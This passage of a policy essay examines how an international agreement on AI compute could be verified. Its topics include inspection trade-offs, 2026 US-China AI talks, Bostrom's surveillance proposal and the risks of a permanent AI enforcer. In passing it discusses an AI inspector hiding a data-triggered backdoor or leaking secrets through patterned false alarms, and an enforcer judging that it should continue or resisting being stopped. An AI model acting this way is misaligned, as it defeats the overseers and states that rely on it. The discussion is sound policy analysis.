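| Hard to distinguish | Widely | Modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons | Almost nothing they could verify |

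A technology can move between rows. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart and the United States stopped asking for inspections. In biotechnology, civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart as the technology spread through the economy. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it is full of trade secrets.

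Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom row, which they call the dead zone. The difference between a military AI system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. Daley places the computing behind advanced AI between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a large cluster is easy to spot, but it may serve shoppers in the morning and an intelligence agency at night. An inspector who checks its chips, network and workload could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

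If a treaty sets a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP and forbids every training run above it, inspectors don't have to determine whether a run is military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when states could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell lorries from army transport. That ban would have been easier to check, but states would have had to give up lorries. A broad ban on large training runs would likewise mean giving up civilian ones.

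Under such a rule, the largest data centres would resemble warships, which are easy to see and tied to many other activities. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. The comparison weakens as the limit falls, since a cluster of 17 chips, just over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, fits in a spare room.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone, instead of whether they possess them. The effects of use are easier to see, but a monitor that watches for them can respond only after the damage is done. Responding late might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would be useless against an AI that could take control from humans once it was running.

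### How the problems feed one another

Spy cameras improved while the warships and silos they watched stayed much the same. AI is harder to inspect because it is what the agreement limits, but it can also analyse the inspectors' evidence and help a cheater hide. Daley argues that an improvement in one of these roles can make another worse.

He works through a modest agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. It would set no ceiling on what either may build. The trouble then develops in four steps:

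1. Each state worries about what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it limits the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home point to this uncertainty and demand a stricter standard.
4. The stricter standard requires more access, which makes the first worry worse.

Better analysis can catch more violations at the second step, but it also makes the first worry more reasonable. A series of reports listing only how many chips were busy may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. If the rival combines these with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, it may be able to work out when the next model is due. It can also store the data and analyse them in ten years with better AI, so a government that agrees to share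 them has to guess what future systems could extract.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) assesses new technologies by three effects: how much one state can see of another without its help, how well the inspected state can show that it controls what the inspectors learn, and how easy it is to hide things. A technology can improve the first and worsen the second.

The third step also has a precedent in the test-ban debate. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, so a cheater could in theory muffle a test. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining risk ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and hide the work. Both sides relied on real physics, but the physics didn't settle how much risk to accept. Critics of a compute treaty could make the same argument about every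 new method for training AI across scattered sites.

Daley describes this as a loop, which may or may not run out of control. If each round of doubt produces a demand half as large as the one before, the demands add up to only twice the first. If each demand is larger than the last, negotiators never finish. Daley offers no measurements to show which case applies to AI, and he aims only to slow the loop down.

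The United States and the Soviet Union escaped a similar dilemma in the 1980s, while negotiating the treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans asked for much less access and devised a sensor for the gate of one factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed no technical details about the others.

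### Whether a yes-or-no answer is enough

That sensor is the model for many proposals on AI. In these proposals, a machine examines the confidential data and reports only whether the site complies, as the secure cluster in the hashing scheme would. Daley calls the requirement here *filterability*, which means that inspectors can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state can check what they collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic proofs can do part of this under stated assumptions. Daley cites recent work that measures and reduces leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it an open question whether a whole inspection regime could withstand a hostile state.

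Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. An inspector who may ask whether more than 500,000 chips are running, then whether more than 750,000 are, and so on, can find the exact number out of a million in 20 questions. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. If everyone expects the answer to be yes 99% of the time, each answer carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, so a hundred answers reveal about as much as eight coin tosses. The timing of the questions can still reveal information, for instance if each one follows the start of a training run.

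A design that reports only yes or no on whether a state is complying works best while the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the accused state will want to see the evidence, and the accuser will want to know what happened. The alarm may also be false, as alarms from a power meter sometimes would be. Someone then has to inspect more closely, which restarts the dispute over access. So these designs weaken the link between detecting violations and revealing secrets, the worst part of Daley's loop, but politicians must still decide how much doubt to accept.

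### An inspector that both rivals could accept

Coe and Vaynman suggest handing the inspection to a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether a state complies. In principle this removes the trade-off, but each state has to believe that the third party will report a violation and that the rival hasn't infiltrated it. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq, was reportedly infiltrated.

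An AI third party could protect secrets better than a human inspector, who remembers what he saw and may have a family that someone can threaten. If engineers run the AI on a sealed computer, release only its verdict and then erase the machine, nobody can question it afterwards. Unlike a power meter, the AI could also read code and training records and judge whether they match what the owner declared.

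Both states would still have to trust the inspecting AI's makers. If American engineers trained it, China would have to consider whether they had taught it to overlook runs containing a particular sequence of data. Such a flaw could be hidden among billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The two countries could train the model together, agree on every piece of training data and each keep a hash of the result, so that neither could later swap in another model. This would make open tampering difficult but wouldn't rule out a flaw that one side had hidden in the data or the chips.

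The inspector is also hard to audit. To test it thoroughly, each state needs a copy, and a state with a copy can practise deceiving it until a disguise works. If the states keep the model secret from the people it inspects, they have to rely on a panel of auditors that both trust. Daley proposes such a panel, which would keep its methods confidential but publish estimates of uncertainty. He accepts that it would achieve little if the governments distrusted its members. An AI that audits the inspector would also need an audit, and the same regress arises with enforcers in general.

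Each state could instead supply its own inspector, and an alarm from either would count. Neither state would then have to trust the other's model to catch violations. But the American inspector would be reading Chinese data, and it could leak secrets by using deliberate false alarms as a code. A site with 100,000 chips would need 2,600 checks a day to catch the smallest runs that require approval. If the inspector gave an answer for each check and only one answer in a thousand was a false alarm, the pattern could carry up to 30 bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in nine days. With one combined verdict a day and equally rare false alarms, leaking the key would take about sixty years. But a daily verdict would come too late to stop a run that takes only a few hours.

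A small, fixed program would be easier to audit than a capable AI, and it is enough for most of the checks on power use and repeated calculations. So it makes sense to give an AI inspector only the work that simpler tools can't do.

Rival states have built verification tools together before agreeing on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar work on AI, but in short cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. Participants would measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it warns them.

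### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a White House summit in September 2026, President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

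The incident channel requires little of either side, because each decides what to disclose. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A country that did not disclose an incident would face no inspection. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

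The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation that uses AI. He said this wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

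On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though he had earlier argued that regulation would help China win. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Another summit may follow in December, when the United States hosts the G20 in Miami.

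None of these announcements commits either country to declare its large training runs, count its chips or admit an inspector. The one substantive promise, about military decisions, would be among the hardest to check. From outside, a weapon that needs an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and armies want to hide the software that would show the difference. By Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, the leaders started with a promise in the dead zone, when one about large data centres would have been easier to check.

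Existing rules in China and the United States would give inspectors little to build on. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that a Chinese safety framework mentions models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves, but the framework is guidance, not law. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access while a company trains a model. Dario Amodei has proposed such access for American laboratories, but his proposal isn't law either.

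### Arguments for and against a deal

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can make a deal without trusting each other. She led Israel's authority against money laundering, a field in which states with little in common enforce shared rules. She thinks Washington and Beijing will not agree on censorship or military use, but neither gains from an AI that escapes control. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or becoming better at manipulating its tests. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both would slow or pause specified work. Verification would only have to make cheating so risky and expensive that compliance is the better choice, the same condition as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

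Most of her warning signs appear inside the laboratory. To see how much research an AI is doing, an evaluator needs access that reveals a company's most valuable methods. The main exception is a sudden rise in computing, which inspectors can measure from further away.

Opponents doubt that arms control suits AI at all. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China keep investing more in it. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says states are competing over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to count AI systems,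 but a weaker one to a treaty that counts chips, since the institute itself includes compute and chip factories in the competition. The remaining objection is that limiting chips would also limit industry, and the side that obeyed the limit would fall behind if the other cheated.

Daley concedes that mutual warning appeals to states that expect any lead in AI to be small and temporary. If the leading state believes its lead will become permanent, it has little reason to share information with the country behind it, and better inspection can't make it want restraint.

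The country that is behind in AI has its own reason to refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States offer a mutual deal and be prepared to restrict trade if China declines. Amodei's essay illustrates the problem by combining a slower pace with measures to preserve the American lead, including a halt to chip sales. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal partly by how it affects the competition.

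Coe and Vaynman's formula suggests that trade pressure can make up for weak verification but can't replace it. In the first example above, the monitor had to notice half of all unsuccessful attempts. If China faced trade restrictions worth 20 whenever there was no deal, the reward for keeping the deal would rise from 20 to 40, the gain from successful cheating would rise from 140 to 160, and the monitor would need to notice only 25% of unsuccessful attempts. But if the monitor notices nothing, the threat doesn't help, because both sides of the inequality grow by the same amount. The example also assumes that the United States would bear its own losses from a trade war and would lift the restrictions once China agreed.

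Recent American policy doesn't meet that last condition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent presented the limits as a way to keep the American lead and did not offer to lift them in return for inspections. He also said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, American threats to withhold chips will put less pressure on it, and inspectors will have to monitor more factories.

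## Who could correct a permanent enforcer

Even if governments settle these disputes and create an enforcer that stops every dangerous AI, the enforcer could still forbid too much, favour whoever controls it, or keep a rule long after the reason for it has gone. People correct ordinary governments by voting them out, moving abroad, waiting for a ruler to die or, as a last resort, rebelling. An enforcer powerful enough to make a ban permanent might take away all these options.

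### The case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it. Nuclear weapons are grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough to make one. Any capable science student there could destroy a city, and no government could keep the method secret or confiscate all the glass.

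His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

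Bostrom sees two general remedies if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. One is policing that stops people before they act, and the other is a global authority that can compel states. Some technologies would require both, since a country that refused to monitor its citizens would be a refuge for anyone planning an attack.

To show how far policing might go, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings for AI to classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can then send a drone or the police, or ask the wearer to explain. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation.

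Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1% of GDP adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

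The number of officers needed depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If it falsely flagged each of eight billion people once a year, and each alarm took ten minutes to review, about 460,000 officers working eight hours every day could review them all. If it falsely flagged each person once a day, 167 million officers would be needed.

The tag would also get around encryption, because it would capture what people type and what appears on their screens. But it would monitor people rather than programs. Someone could start an AI agent with one harmless-looking command, and the agent could then work for weeks without doing anything a camera would detect. So preventing dangerous AI would still require a way to judge programs.

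### Bostrom's reservations

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build this system. He says almost nothing about its drawbacks until late in the paper because, he explains, they are already well known. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum post critical of his remedies, acknowledges that Bostrom presents vulnerability as one reason for surveillance that other reasons might outweigh.

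The drawbacks he does mention are serious. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball is also risky, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Governments could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could turn it on. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might still reduce the danger of tyranny if it kept governments from building a worse one in a panic.

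### Tyranny without rivals or successors

The economist Bryan Caplan warns that uniting the world against catastrophe might be more dangerous than the catastrophes. In a 2005 Econlib preview of a book chapter on totalitarianism, he asked why the main totalitarian regimes had ended or softened so soon. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before other countries defeated it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

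Caplan argues that a regime lasts only if each ruler's successor is equally committed. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their faith in the system. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government. A permanent governing AI doesn't grow old, so it might never need a successor, and if it ruled the whole world there would be no freer country to compare it with.

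The AI might still have to replace itself with newer versions. But any method that let a good enforcer trust its successor would also help a bad one pass on its goals.

Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's post, replied that a planned world government would be less prone to tyranny because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. An enforcer against dangerous AI would always have a similar justification, because it could claim at any time that somebody was about to build dangerous AI, and only the enforcer would have the evidence.

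In a passage that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts at least another thousand at 5%. He admitted that this involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea. Still, even a small risk matters when it is weighed against Bostrom's argument. Suppose surveillance prevents a devastation that would otherwise happen with probability *v*, but adds a probability *t* of lasting tyranny, and that the tyranny would be *k* times as bad. Surveillance is worth having only if

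v > k × t

If *t* is 5% and the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is justified only if it prevents a devastation that was more than 5% likely. If the tyranny is ten times as bad as the devastation, the threshold rises to 50%. Civilisation could recover from the smallest disasters that meet Bostrom's definition, but perhaps not from a tyranny that nobody can end, so *k* could be well above one. If the alternative is human extinction, most people would probably put *k* below one. The case for surveillance is therefore much stronger against an AI that would kill everyone than against one that would cause a terrible but survivable disaster.

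### Whether people can be free under a kind ruler

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even a perfectly kind AI ruler would leave people unfree. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A pet with a generous owner, for example, may roam the whole house, but only while the owner permits it.

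A state can govern without dominating if citizens can challenge its decisions and stop it when its reasons don't convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. Sparrow argues that people would have no such check on a superintelligence, so they would depend on its goodwill even if it treated them well.

Sparrow argues that people would be at the mercy of even an AI that was certain never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this on a superintelligence, and warns that fixed motives could make matters worse if the AI's idea of human interests differed from people's own.

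Sparrow's premise applies equally to humans. By Pettit's definition, the members of a treaty body would dominate everyone if they could see everything people do, had machines to carry out their orders, and couldn't be overthrown. This would be true no matter how conscientious they were. Replacing the AI with such a body therefore doesn't answer the objection.

The council in MIRI's draft treaty would have much less power. It would depend on inspectors and soldiers who could refuse orders, and on governments that could withdraw. An American could vote against a president who supported it, but a Kenyan would have no vote on American or Chinese policy, and the council could have her country's chips seized. By Pettit's standard, it would therefore dominate her to some extent. The main protection is that enforcement needs many people's cooperation. Robots and automatic surveillance would remove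 that protection under human rulers too.

The premise also implies that much of the present world is under domination, because states with nuclear weapons can already destroy countries that have no say in their decisions. Sparrow could accept this, but then people are choosing between degrees of domination. His own proposal to halt research that might lead to superintelligence has the same difficulty. If home computers eventually became powerful enough to produce it, enforcing the halt could require a power that he would also call domination.

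### The "Sysop vs. Liberty" exchange

On a mailing list in March 2001, Jim Fehlinger raised a more practical worry about the Sysop, Yudkowsky's imagined superintelligence that controls all physical action. Because "forever is such a long time", he argued, the Sysop might change in some unforeseen way and need correcting. He asked whether its makers would program it to shut down once people had developed far enough. He also asked whether someone could take control of their own computing matter and leave, alone or with a friend, and whether everyone could unanimously decide to abandon the Sysop.

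In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the Sysop's role would need no programmed end, because the Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had concluded that this role served people best. It would give up the role if changed circumstances made it harmful, and would never take it on if it was unnecessary from the start. After a breakdown, people could leave in a "lifeboat" without a Sysop. Torture might then return to the universe, but the alternative would have been extinction.

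This answer works if the role goes wrong but the AI stays sound, because the AI could notice that the world no longer needed a Sysop and step down. But Fehlinger was also asking about a change in the AI itself. If the change affected its goals or judgement, the damaged AI would be deciding whether it should continue, and it might sincerely conclude that it should. Yudkowsky thought such a breakdown totally implausible, so the answer depends on Friendliness surviving every later change.

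It also assumes that the AI can tell what serves people better, including when they disagree with it, and that people can still manage without it. A population that has relied on an enforcer for centuries may have no institutions or defences of its own. Only the Sysop can start the process, so if everyone voted to end it and it judged them mistaken, the vote would not be binding.

Yudkowsky didn't take up the questions about leaving in normal times. He could hardly have promised an unconditional exit, because a group that left could found the torture community that the Sysop exists to prevent. A ban on dangerous AI has the same problem, since people outside its reach could build one and return with it. According to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, a world government is dangerous partly because people it harms can't "vote with their feet". If the ban didn't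 reach everywhere, they would have somewhere to go, but someone could also build a dangerous AI there.

### How long a mistake could last

*Lock-in* means that some feature of the world becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. The forum post *What is lock-in* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which a general AI's values are locked in if the AI is a singleton and its values don't change. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make lock-in technically feasible for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and later generations reinterpret the rules, but an AI institution could store a detailed record of its original goals and check itself against it.

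Keeping the record intact would be fairly easy. Suppose the institution holds 11 copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and annually restores any corrupted copies to match the majority. If the failures are independent, the chance that six or more copies fail in the same year is about 4 in 10 billion. Over a million years, the risk is about 0.04%. But this method would preserve any error in the original goals for just as long.

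An intact record doesn't guarantee that an institution will survive or interpret the record correctly. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* describes its own author's main treatment of lock-in, which his series of essays about AI had relied on, as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a more detailed case, but only about what is possible, and nobody can test an institution for a million years. A much shorter period would still be bad enough to matter to someone deciding whether to create a permanent enforcer, because a mistake that lasted three hundred years would outlive everyone who had agreed to it.

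An AI can do lasting harm even if it follows its goal perfectly. The Gatekeeper, for example, has the single rule that nobody may build a second superintelligence. If mathematicians later proved that a design for one was safe and could cure most diseases, the Gatekeeper would still forbid it, because its rule makes no exception for safe or beneficial designs. People might never learn how much they were losing, since it might take a second superintelligence to show them.

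### Conditions for ending a ban

A fixed term, such as the 200 years Goertzel gave his AI Nanny, is easy to check. But whoever sets it has to guess how long people will need, and the ban may end before anyone knows how to build a safe successor. A renewable term would be more flexible. For example, the enforcer's authority could lapse every ten years unless people voted to extend it. That would help only if the enforcer couldn't control what voters heard before the vote or stay in power after losing it.

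People could instead agree on a condition for lifting the ban, such as having a reliable way to verify that an AI is safe. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as closing when protection becomes affordable, which suggests another possible condition. But he allows that there may never be protection against some technologies, in which case the ban would never end. The ban could also block the research needed to meet its condition, because safety research often overlaps with work that makes AI more capable.

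Divided control would let outsiders intervene without waiting for a date or a discovery. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system needs permission from several independent parties to operate and gives each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. The number of parties that must agree to stop the enforcer matters a great deal. Suppose five groups share control. In any year, each has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to end a sound ban. If the enforcer has gone wrong, each has a 70% chance of noticing and wanting to stop it.

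| Keys needed to stop the enforcer | Chance of ending a sound ban in a year | Chance of stopping a bad enforcer in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.8% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% |

The first row describes a system that needs every party's permission to run. Any one of them can stop it, which is far too easy if one lapse is enough for a catastrophe. Three keys look like a better compromise if the groups judge independently, as the calculation assumes. But an enforcer that gave all five groups the same false evidence could mislead them together. The keys also have to work even if the enforcer resists. Cutting the power to a building might stop a surveillance centre, but it wouldn't stop an AI that controlled the power station.

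### The risk of tyranny without an agreement

MIRI argues that racing to build superintelligence is more likely to lead to authoritarianism than the proposed agreement is. This is plausible as long as dangerous AI requires thousands of chips. The winner of a race might gain power over everyone else, with no treaty, inspectors or rival to restrain it. Under the agreement, the United States and China would remain separate powers, and inspectors would count chips in data centres without watching people at home.

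The comparison becomes less favourable to the agreement as AI methods improve. The draft treaty already provides for questioning researchers about their work, and if a few consumer chips became enough to build dangerous AI, its members would have to choose between letting the ban fail and monitoring private homes. MIRI's reply also compares the agreement only with a race that somebody wins, which leaves out the possibility that many parties have advanced AI and none can rule the others.

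### Defence without a single ruler

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann prefer this possibility. They describe civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, made up of people, companies, states and machines with different aims. It has no single goal that somebody could specify wrongly, and its members have learned over thousands of years to cooperate and restrain one another. They argue that if designers could control the first advanced AI well enough to give it good aims, they could also prevent it from taking over and distribute the technology among many parties.

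But designing the first AI well affects only that AI, and distribution would require restraint from everyone who later built one. Peterson and colleagues therefore want software that is hard to attack. Engineers have known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s, including capability-based security, which gives each program only the permissions it needs. The obstacle is a multi-trillion-dollar industry that companies have built on insecure foundations. seL4, the core of an operating system, is an encouraging example. It has a formal proof of security and withstood a full-scale test attack, though the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware that aren't strictly true.

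One proposal for guarding against physical weapons, such as engineered organisms, is a network of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal data to humans only when agreed warning signs appear. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a related programme called Thinthread, which encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. Technical safeguards can therefore protect privacy only while the people in charge keep them.

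The network would also need to use force. Its monitors would act immediately against any monitor that malfunctioned, and Peterson and colleagues concede that together they would hold "an effective monopoly of force". From outside, the network would look much like a singleton, though no one party would control it. A flaw in one monitor would be easier to correct than a flaw in a single ruler. But if most monitors shared the flaw, they might treat the sound ones as malfunctioning.

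Setting up the network could be dangerous too. Peterson and colleagues want all sides to deploy it at the same moment, but one might be ready first, and its rivals might attack out of fear of what it would do. They see "no simple answer" to this problem. They also expect that, before general AI arrives, attack software that can find new flaws while in contact with its target will overwhelm today's computer systems. Secure replacements would have to spread before then, and they doubt that even a major attack would persuade companies to adopt them.

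Some attacks may be too fast for any defence. The easily made bomb Bostrom imagines would destroy a city before anyone could respond, so a decentralised network would have to detect the preparations. Peterson and colleagues accept that preventing biological attacks would take monitoring comparable to that of a pervasive surveillance state. Their network would therefore have to observe nearly as much as Bostrom's tags, but it would reveal far less to other people.
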